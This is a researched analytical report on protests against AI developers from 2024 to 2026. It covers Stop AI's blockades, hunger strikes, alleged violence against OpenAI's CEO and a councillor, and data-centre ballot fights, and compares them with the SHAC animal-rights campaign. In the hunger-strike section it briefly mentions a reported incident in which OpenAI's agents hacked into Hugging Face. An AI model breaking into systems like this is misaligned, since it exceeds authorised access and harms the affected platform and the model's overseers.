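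Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence to draw attention to a cause. Reichstadter had already done so in 2022, when he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI.

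The Band of Mercy's founders left the Hunt Saboteurs out of similar impatience, but they turned to arson within about a year. Stop AI committed to nonviolence from the start and has kept to it as a group, although one of its founders allegedly did not.

Stop AI has also been hostile to more moderate critics of AI. In 2025 one of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and funds much AI safety work. Another protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also warns about the risks. Moderates therefore had reasons to keep their distance from Stop AI even before anyone connected with it threatened violence.

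### The blockades of OpenAI

Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February 2025 they chained the front doors shut and sat in front of them until police took several people away. The offices were closed that Saturday, so the blockade is unlikely to have slowed OpenAI's work. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that the protesters who were prosecuted readily admitted blocking the company and took the case to trial for the publicity.

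Their lawyers wanted to use a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, and sought Altman's testimony to support it. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena on stage during one of his public appearances. A judge later quashed it.

One of the defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, was a retired lecturer who had taught computer science for over 40 years. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury still found her guilty of all four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly.

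Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed the charge of obstructing a business because of First Amendment concerns. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, which credits would cut to seven, and ordered to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. The US law that protects animal enterprises does not cover AI companies, so the court treated the blockade as a minor local crime.

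Court orders have not stopped Reichstadter. Police arrested him at OpenAI in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away, and arrested him again outside Anthropic in November 2026. Injunctions like those against SHAC's open organisers are much less effective against someone who wants to be arrested.

Stop AI remained very small. About 20 members and one news outlet came to its press conference on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial. It has since begun demonstrating at City Hall because, in Kaufmyn's words, the legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

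### The marches and occupations of 2026

Lawful marches have drawn larger crowds. In March 2026 a coalition called Stop the AI Race marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The organiser Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some carrying PauseAI banners (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*).

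On 10 August more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. After two hours police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organised the protest. Their banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and one organiser talked about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections, but did not mention extinction.

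The protests on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut had the same mixture of causes. More than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, many to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Police arrested about four people who had blocked the front doors, including Reichstadter (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026). A police lieutenant said all four would be released with a ticket and a court date (Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

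In New York the same day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building, where Anthropic's executives were ringing the opening bell. These protesters instead feared that an AI crash would wipe out ordinary people's pensions, and they objected to the American military's use of Anthropic's models, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that they came from climate, socialist, housing and other groups, and that some of their signs read "Stop Tech Oligarchs".

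SHAC's demonstrations were about as large but far more frequent, and they had a single demand. A supplier could meet it by dropping Huntingdon, whereas no single concession by Anthropic would have satisfied both the San Francisco and New York crowds. A broad alliance can attract more people, but it makes it harder for a company or government to know what would end the protests.

### The hunger strikes

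In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted the company to stop developing its most advanced AI. He stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Trazzi had begun a similar fast outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter started, but ended it sooner. Neither company responded publicly.

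Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the stock market debut. A second protester joined for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with Callender at a table set with empty plates. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026).

Callender listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them were met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out. Four depend on a company or a government:

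- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products
- Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty
- governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

The other four are reasons Callender might end the hunger strike anyway, such as failing health or a better use of the time. The warning is the only condition that Anthropic could easily meet. It would have to include an account of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next. A hunger strike can put moral pressure on a company without frightening its staff, but the 2025 strikes brought press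 coverage and no concessions.

Pho describes a gap between how urgent these campaigners think the danger is and how little most of them are willing to do about it. Kaufmyn has said there is a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and someone who believes that might be expected to do more than picket. Most of the movement has answered that democratic methods are right and more likely to work, as Elmore did when she described her lobbying in Congress. But an activist who loses faith in those methods still holds a belief that seems to justify almost anything, and this worries the movement's critics.

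### The co-founder who disappeared

Sam Kirchner's case was an early reason to worry about violence. In November 2025, Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, was broadening the group's message beyond extinction, and Kirchner objected. Kirchner allegedly hit Hall several times in the head after Hall refused to give him access to the group's money. According to Hall, Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", but later apologised.

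Stop AI expelled Kirchner and, fearing he might get a weapon, warned the police and the AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go there and "murder people", although members of Stop AI told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. No attack took place. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner because he had missed a hearing about the blockades, and he was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began. No court has considered the alleged assault or threats.

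Stop AI reported one of its own founders to the police, whereas SHAC's organisers mostly didn't even condemn the secret cells' crimes. A closer precedent for Stop AI's decision is the hunt saboteur who offered a reward for information about the Band of Mercy.

### The shots in Indianapolis

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. Gibson said the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers" on the doorstep, according to the television station WRTV. Days earlier a city commission had approved a data centre that Gibson supported in his district.

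Police called the shooting an isolated, targeted attack. They had not identified a suspect at the time, and the FBI was helping with the investigation, CBS News reported. Without a suspect, the note is the only public evidence of motive. Protect Martindale Brightwood, a neighbourhood group formed to oppose the data centre, condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence "define this movement", according to Mirror Indy (2026).

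Gibson still supported the data center after the shooting, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). This does not prove the shooting had no effect, because the commission had already voted and he had little left to decide. Councillors in other cities who have yet to vote might be more easily frightened, and this might go unnoticed. The case is only partly comparable with an attack on an AI developer, because Gibson is a politician and the dispute was about a building.

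### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Four days later, on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. No public reports connect the two attacks.

Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama told security guards at OpenAI he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document that opposed AI companies and listed the names and addresses of their executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He allegedly also had a jug of kerosene.

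California has charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded not guilty. The Justice Department (2026) has also filed a federal complaint accusing him of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes a firebomb. When it announced the federal charges, the department quoted an FBI official who promised "the full force of law enforcement" against destructive acts aimed at the technology sector.

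In June police were still trying to find out whether the suspect in the OpenAI firebomb attack had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama's mental health may matter more to the outcome. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. The court heard in July that his diagnosis would make him eligible for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it then. Courthouse News reported that a prosecutor complained in the spring that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and that the defence replied it had handed over what it intended to use.

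In July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. At the time of the July hearing, the claims about what Moreno-Gama did and why were still allegations. If prosecutors prove them, his case will resemble the attacks on scientists in California more than SHAC's campaign, because he would have gone to a person's home without any known organisation choosing the target.

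### Who got the blame

Journalists soon found that Moreno-Gama had used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

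Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the movement's language. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that constant warnings of extinction from prominent people were bound to push some followers, particularly young and anxious ones, towards extreme acts. Elmore told Goldman that critics were smearing her group by linking it to a horrible event.

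The groups can't answer Weiss-Blatt's argument by showing that Moreno-Gama never belonged to them, because it doesn't depend on membership. If the list of executives was his, the campaign against AI probably influenced whom he chose to attack. But many people have heard the same warnings, some of them from the heads of the companies. If the defence is right about his psychosis, he might have fixed on some other danger had he never heard of AI. One case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

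Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He recommended engaging with the peaceful groups because he thinks ignoring their concerns can push a few people towards violence. He cited the Luddites, but the history of the animal rights movement only partly supports his view. British ministers had been slow to act on reform when the Band of Mercy formed, yet the worst bombings came in the same decade that Parliament passed the 1986 Act.

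Some people inside the movement also criticised its rhetoric. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, a podcast host it had just hired as director of public engagement, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks.

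### What the public thinks

Many people share the activists' concern. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), but someone can think so without wanting a ban or approving of a blockade. Their worries also need not involve extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people who were giving up ChatGPT over military uses, privacy, artists' livelihoods, electricity costs or dislike of Donald Trump.

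Public opinion of the protesters is harder to judge. Kaufmyn's jury convicted her after hearing Russell's testimony, but jurors have to apply the law whatever they think of the cause. The experiments on animal rights and climate protests, none of which concerned AI, suggest that Stop AI's blockades would reduce support for Stop AI without doing much harm to the wider cause, and might make PauseAI slightly more popular by comparison.

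PauseAI might not get that benefit, though, because it is hard to tell apart from Stop AI. The two groups have easily confused names and some shared history, and reporters covered them together after the Altman attack. It is also unclear who belongs to Stop AI. The group says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, but he stood with its members on the steps of City Hall before Kaufmyn's trial, and news reports of his arrest in November 2026 still called him its co-founder.

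## Could pressure on partners, sites and customers work against AI developers?

Lawful campaigns have stopped dozens of American data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. As far as public reports show, these campaigns have not yet made any developer change how it builds its models. One reason is that firms that do business with an AI developer earn far more from it than Huntingdon's partners earned from Huntingdon. Another is that developers can often replace a site they lose.

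Much of SHAC's success came from fear, so a fair comparison for AI covers only lawful methods, such as boycotts, divestment (selling a company's shares in protest), shareholder resolutions, rules on what governments buy, and objections to building plans.

### What a partner would lose by leaving

In the calculation for Huntingdon's partners, a firm weighed the profit it would lose by leaving (P) against the cost of extra security and possible attacks. A lawful campaign threatens no attacks, so the partner only has to consider the customers, staff and reputation it might lose by staying. If that loss is R, the firm does better to leave if

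R > P

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company makes $2 billion a year in profit by renting computers to an AI developer, and campaigners persuade 500,000 of its other customers to leave. If each customer brought in $40 of profit a year, the boycott would cost the company $20 million a year, or 1% of what it would lose by dropping the developer. Campaigners would need to persuade 50 million customers to leave to match that loss. A small supplier might have less to lose and leave sooner, but the developer could replace it, as Huntingdon could replace its cleaners.

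The largest American technology companies are expected to spend more than $800 billion this year on data centres and AI, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than $90 million an hour. The loan that nearly closed Huntingdon in 2001 was about £22 million, which is less than an hour of this spending even after inflation. Huntingdon was also unusually weak by then, because its loan had expired and it had already lost customers over the 1997 film.

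Some developers depend less on outside firms in any case. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which supplies its money and its data centres.

Divestment and shareholder resolutions became possible at Anthropic in November, when the company went public. But an investor who sells shares needs a buyer, so divestment mostly changes who owns the company. It hurts the company only if enough people sell to lower the share price and make it harder to raise money. Shareholder resolutions are usually advisory in the United States, and most of the people voting will have bought shares because they expect the company to grow. Campaigners might still use a resolution to make managers answer questions in public.

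The British government rescued Huntingdon in 2001, only after commercial firms had left. The American government already supports AI construction, and President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centres. If a campaign drove away a partner that a developer could not do without, the federal government would probably have at least as strong a reason to step in as the British government had. This is an inference from one case, and several American states are now moving in the opposite direction from the federal government.

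### Learning from the campaigns for farm animals

Campaigns for farm animals are a more hopeful precedent than SHAC. In 2023 a researcher who had studied several social movements argued that AI safety groups should copy these campaigns. Campaigners asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. They began with polite meetings, and turned to petitions, protests and bad publicity if a company refused.

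More than 3,400 companies have now made this promise, and the share of American hens living outside cages has risen from 10% to 46%, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds the movement, commissioned the study. Some American states have also banned eggs from caged hens, so the companies' promises don't explain the whole rise. But campaigners could check whether companies kept their promises, and according to a finding cited in the 2023 argument, 88% of those whose deadline had passed had done so.

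Coefficient Giving also points to concentration in the food industry. The four largest American food retailers increased their market share from 13% to 33% after 1990, so a promise from one chain affected many farms. AI development is also concentrated, which should help campaigners in the same way.

The researcher thought that the AI safety movement had policy experts and protest groups such as PauseAI, but needed groups in between, with permanent staff who would press particular companies for particular changes over several years. Farm-animal groups also divide the work, with some acting as friendly advisers while others apply pressure. The researcher drew on other causes too, including campaigns that had persuaded coffee chains to join Fair Trade schemes.

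The main objection, raised by a former corporate campaigner for farm animals, is that giving in could cost an AI developer far more than it costs a food company. A food company gives in when resisting a campaign costs more than meeting its demand, and the cost of switching to cage-free eggs is limited. If a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and cage-free ones cost 15% more, switching costs it $1.5 million a year. An AI developer that delays a model for extra safety tests might lose its place in a race worth much more, and nobody can put an upper limit on that loss.

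The reply was that the race also makes disruption more damaging to developers, because one that fears falling behind by a few months should want to avoid anything that slows it down, including a long public dispute. The campaigner partly accepted this.

Both points are right, and they largely cancel out. Suppose a week's lead over rivals is worth $100 million to a developer. Tests that delay its model by four weeks cost it $400 million, while a campaign that wastes one week of its time costs it $100 million, so it refuses the tests. If the race becomes fiercer and a week is worth $1 billion, both costs rise tenfold and the developer still refuses. Its choice depends on whether the demand or the campaign would delay it longer. Lawful campaigns rarely delay a company by many weeks, so they should do best with demands that take almost no time to meet, such as publishing the results of tests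 the company already runs. But if a campaign mainly reduces subscriptions rather than wasting time, a fiercer race does make refusal more likely.

The campaigner also worried about vague promises. Food companies readily said they cared about animals, but were much less willing to commit to a written standard. In 2023 there was no agreement on what counted as a proper safety test for an AI model. Animal groups had faced a similar problem when they wanted companies to use healthier chicken breeds before anyone knew which were best, so they asked companies to commit to whichever breeds an independent certifier later approved. AI campaigners could ask for the same kind of commitment on safety tests if there were a certifier both sides trusted.

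### What AI campaigns have won so far

No AI campaign seems to have won anything like the cage-free promises. The hunger strikes of 2025 failed, and people gave up ChatGPT for such different reasons that they could not make a single demand of OpenAI.

AI campaigners have had trouble finding a demand that a company could accept and that would also do much to reduce the danger they fear. The current hunger striker's demand for a warning on Anthropic's products comes closest to a cage-free promise, because it is specific, cheap and easy to check. But a warning would not slow AI research, so it would not have the kind of effect that a cage-free promise has on how hens live.

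The clearest concession from a developer concerns OpenAI's data centres. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that under its new terms the company pays for upgrades to the electricity grid and makes no secret deals with local officials. OpenAI met this standard only in July, when it cancelled a confidentiality agreement with a county in Georgia. Kump does not report what persuaded the company, but opposition to data centres had been growing all year. The terms fit the cage-free pattern well, because they cost OpenAI a limited amount and a county can check whether the company has kept its word.

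### Why towns can refuse

Opponents of data centres have an advantage that critics of AI models lack, because local officials can often refuse permission to build. A town that refuses loses tax revenue and some jobs, just as a bank that drops an AI developer loses its business, but residents may expect a data centre to bring higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on the water supply. Officials who approve one may also lose their seats. In Festus, Missouri, residents replaced every councillor up for re-election after the council approved a data centre, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

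*Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes developers responding by offering communities cash and amenities in return for their approval. This is the lawful counterpart of Huntingdon paying its cleaner more to stay, and AI companies can afford much larger offers than Huntingdon could.

Opposition to data centres spread quickly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first American referendum aimed at limiting future data centres, and voters approved it by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). President Trump backed a project there. The measure requires the city to get voters' approval for tax incentives, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. MultiState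 also reported that Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium and that campaigners elsewhere were turning to ballot measures.

By November, data center opponents were winning almost everywhere they could get a measure on the ballot. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform* (LeRoy, 2026) gave a later count in which 44 of 45 measures had passed, with an average of 77% of the vote. In Ohio, voters approved restrictions in all ten cities and villages that worked with the group Conserve Ohio.

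Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a network of industry-backed political committees, whose donors included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races around the country before the election, with little success. The new governors of Georgia and Texas have called for pauses in data center construction.

These voters were mostly concerned with local issues, not AI itself. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. This matters for campaigners who fear extinction from AI, because a developer could satisfy many of these residents by paying for its own power and building farther away,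 and then train the same model.

### Counting the projects that stopped

Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has affected, and their figures differ a good deal.

| Organisation | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
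| Heatmap News | July to September | Investment cancelled | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September | 16 projects stopped | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both include delayed projects, some of which may still go ahead. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, has a total for July to September that is about half of Heatmap's. Heatmap News says its own figures are probably too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their costs.

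The totals also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Data Center Watch estimated $98 billion for March to June 2025, well above its figure for spring 2026, although there were far fewer opposition groups in 2025. A few very large projects can probably change a quarter's total substantially.

Relae's smaller count gives the best idea of how projects ended. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. That article and *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) both put the count a year earlier at seven. A rejection or ban is good evidence that officials stopped a project, but a withdrawal is weaker evidence because the developer may have lost its funding or found a better site.

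Some developers do say why they withdrew. *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026) reports that Diode Ventures cancelled a project in rural Texas in July and attributed the decision to Governor Greg Abbott's tougher stance. Large companies sometimes withdraw too. Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after local opposition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*.

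Heatmap News estimates that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, and that about half of the projects that met such opposition this year were cancelled. That is a much higher success rate than SHAC could have claimed against Huntingdon's large customers. But projects that were already in trouble may be easier to stop. A total of cancelled projects also doesn't show whether AI developers still have enough sites, just as SHAC's total of departed partners didn't show whether Huntingdon still had the one bank it needed.

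### Do the projects only move?

Many of the cancelled projects may have gone elsewhere. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after the November votes that investment would go "to other communities that have not shut themselves off", according to Kump. He had an interest in making refusal look futile, but there are examples of projects moving.

In May, the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted six to one against a data centre on city land. In June, the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on 88.5 acres of public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres, covering more than 24,000 acres in six Western states.

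A state can also take the decision away from its towns. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certain large data centres from county and city rules on matters such as zoning and noise. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted against rezoning farmland for a project in OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate programme. The parties settled the dispute and construction went ahead, the Miami Herald reported.

Some places want data centers that others oppose. Meta has committed more than $50 billion to its largest campus, in a Louisiana parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Kump notes that many people there see it as a rare opportunity. Projects therefore tend to move to places that are poorer or have less power to refuse.

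Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the cancelled projects reappeared, just as nobody traced the experiments planned for Cambridge's primate centre. If developers rebuilt three-quarters of Heatmap's $260 billion elsewhere, opponents would have prevented $65 billion of construction, or about 8% of what the largest companies will spend this year. The comparison is rough because a project's cost is usually spread over several years.

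Moving still takes time and money. Developers in Texas now have to seek a community's permission, which they rarely needed before (Martin, 2026, *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers*). They may also have fewer places to go. Kump cites an estimate that about 40% of the capacity awaiting construction is planned for states whose incoming governors have promised to stop or pause building. Governments have also begun to set limits before anyone proposes a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide by the Federation of American Scientists, reviewed 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 33 of which passed in 2026. So although a single refusal does little, local opposition could slow the whole industry if enough places refuse at once.

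A pause may also be weaker than it sounds. Abbott paused approvals in Texas in the summer, but an October report found that the state had continued to issue permits.

### Rivals, other countries and common rules

Pressure on one animal research business could move work elsewhere instead of ending it. Laboratories could buy guinea pigs from other breeders after Darley Oaks closed, and ministers feared that drug companies would leave Britain if Huntingdon did. AI work can also move to a rival, without anyone building anything. If a boycott persuades a million people to leave one chatbot, most of them will probably use another, and that chatbot's developer will have more money to train its next model.

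How much it matters that work can move elsewhere depends on what the campaigners want. A resident who objects to noise gets what they want if the data centre moves to another state. A campaigner for animal welfare gains only if the new laboratory treats its animals better than the old one. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction gains almost nothing, since the danger is the same wherever the model is trained. They may even lose if the work passes to a less careful company. The move could still help them by causing a delay, if governments use the time to make rules.

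The European Union dealt with displacement in cosmetics by banning both animal tests and the sale of newly tested products. A company could still test a lipstick on rabbits abroad, but it could not rely on those tests to sell the lipstick in Europe. The rule applied to every competitor, so obeying it put no company at a disadvantage.

Government purchasing could work in a similar way for AI. If a government bought only from developers whose models had passed an outside safety test, every company that wanted the contracts would have to meet the same requirement. The rule would not bind a developer that could do without the contracts, and a government that relied heavily on one model might be reluctant to enforce it.

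The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would go much further. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws to make the technology safe. Those laws would have to do three main things:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release
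- ensure that workers share in the economic gains
- let affected communities accept or reject new data centres.

A nationwide halt would prevent developers from moving a project from Ohio to West Virginia. The bill would also try to stop them from moving it abroad, by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training or use, to any country without comparable laws. This could work only while other countries depended on American hardware, and it would give them a strong reason to make their own. The bill went to a Senate committee in March and would need support from a government that has been promoting data centre construction.

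Sanders's bill quotes the heads of two developers on this problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Neither promise requires either company to act until the others agree, so campaigners cannot tell from these statements how either company would respond to a binding rule.

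## What keeps such a conflict from escalating?

Lawful pressure has won little from AI developers so far, and campaigners who decide it never will may be tempted to try harsher tactics. Animal rights militants often used such tactics, yet nobody died during SHAC's fifteen-year campaign. This was partly because of policing, but the activists also held back, mainly because a killing would have wrecked their campaign. Critics of AI have similar reasons for restraint, which companies and governments can weaken by treating lawful critics as dangerous.

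### What held SHAC back

Ellefsen and Busher argue that policing alone cannot explain why SHAC stopped short of killing. Its activists often had the opportunity, and repression tends to push part of a movement towards more extreme tactics. The researchers therefore looked for restraint among the activists themselves, and found both strategic and moral reasons for it.

The strategy needed both the open groups, which chose the targets, and the secret cells. The open groups would have lost public sympathy and faced a police crackdown if the violence had increased, and without their direction the cells had no realistic chance of closing the company. More violence also seemed unnecessary, because threats and property damage had already driven firms away. The theft of Gladys Hammond's body fits this explanation, because nobody repeated the tactic even though it appeared to have worked. One former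 ALF prisoner called it a "master stroke" in the short term and a public relations disaster in the long term.

Moral principles were a weaker restraint. Activists in both wings professed non-violence, but some counted only injury to people or animals as violence, so their principles did not rule out arson and threats. A few openly argued for attacking people. Much of the movement criticised them or took what they said as bluster.

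The hope of winning also restrained activists. Some militants had sent letter bombs in the 1980s and 1990s, but in SHAC's first two years activists mostly blocked entrances, ran into buildings and camped with banners outside the homes of directors and shareholders. The camps must have frightened the residents, though one organiser remembered them as peaceful. Even the secret cells became less extreme for a while because they believed the campaign was winning.

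This explanation is partly a reconstruction, because Ellefsen and Busher did not ask their interviewees directly about restraint. Most of those interviewees came from the open groups and had reason to remember themselves as principled. Luck also mattered. The physical violence that did occur almost always happened when somebody tried to stop activists who were damaging property, so whether an arson attack stayed non-violent depended on whether the owner came out to intervene.

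### Where the restraint failed

The restraint weakened in 2001. Ellefsen and Busher attribute this to a mixture of disappointment and repression, and the dates suggest that disappointment came first. The attack on Brian Cass took place in February, a month after an American investor had rescued Huntingdon. A court jailed SHAC's three founders for six months that November.

Repression seems to have mattered more afterwards. One activist said that if people were arrested for shouting "Evil!" outside the laboratory, they "may as well resort to more militant actions". Another thought the secret attacks became more frequent and more serious as the police clamped down on the open groups. In the first three months of 2004 the drug industry counted 32 directors who had received threatening visits at home, compared with 10 in the whole of 2003. It also counted nine incidents with incendiary devices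 between 2005 and 2007. After an arson attack in Germany in 2009, the group responsible said it was prepared to do "physical harm" if necessary, but it does not seem to have done so.

SHAC involved fewer bombs than earlier activism but far more attacks on people's homes, so whether it was less violent depends on the measure. Ellefsen and Busher accept that the smaller attacks may have had a greater effect in total. Avoiding deaths is therefore a low standard for an AI campaign, which could meet it and still make hundreds of people afraid to go home.

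Unlike SHAC, PauseAI and Stop AI have the advantage of not needing to frighten anyone. But they have less reason for hope than SHAC had in its first two years. Activists who fear human extinction have marched, fasted and gone to jail without winning a concession from any developer. Opponents of data centres, by contrast, have been winning nearly every local vote, which gives them good reason to keep using the ballot.

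### Do clear rules prevent violence?

Russell Lundberg, a security researcher at Sam Houston State University, thinks that organisation usually prevents violence, at least at first. His example, in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, is New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who stood to lose their work to driverless cars. They lobbied through their 28,000-member union without attacking anything, and eventually the state withdrew a plan for robotaxis and the city let a permit for testing them expire. An organisation gives people a way to act on a grievance, and its leaders want to keep the action legal. Lundberg worries more about new graduates who are losing entry-level jobs to AI and have no union.

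He adds that organisation can have the opposite effect later, when a movement takes up a scattered grievance and sustains it for years. SHAC had some of both effects. It gave the secret cells a reason not to kill, but it also gave them names and a plan, which made them much more effective at intimidation.

The AI groups deal with this problem by expelling people. PauseAI expelled the two men who went on to found Stop AI, and Stop AI later expelled one of them, Sam Kirchner, after he allegedly hit a colleague. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, reportedly stopped posting on Stop AI's forum once he learned that talk of violence would get him banned. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but if the charges are true, it did not change his mind about violence.

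Expulsion might leave the most impatient people with nobody to argue with them. The founders of the Band of Mercy turned to arson within about a year of leaving the Hunt Saboteurs. But they left by choice, and neither their case nor Kirchner's shows what would have happened if they had stayed in their groups. Keeping militants close can also expose organisers to prosecution, as it did at SHAC. A group that expels someone can at least warn others, as Stop AI did when it told the police and the AI companies about Kirchner. It might also help if somebody who knows the person stays in touch afterwards, although that is a guess.

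No group controls what its former members read or hear. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at Bath, says "lone wolf" is a misleading label because such people belong to a digital ecosystem. According to Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of an American health insurer, and spoke in a podcast interview months before the attack about "Luigi'ing" other executives. If so, he found his model outside the AI groups.

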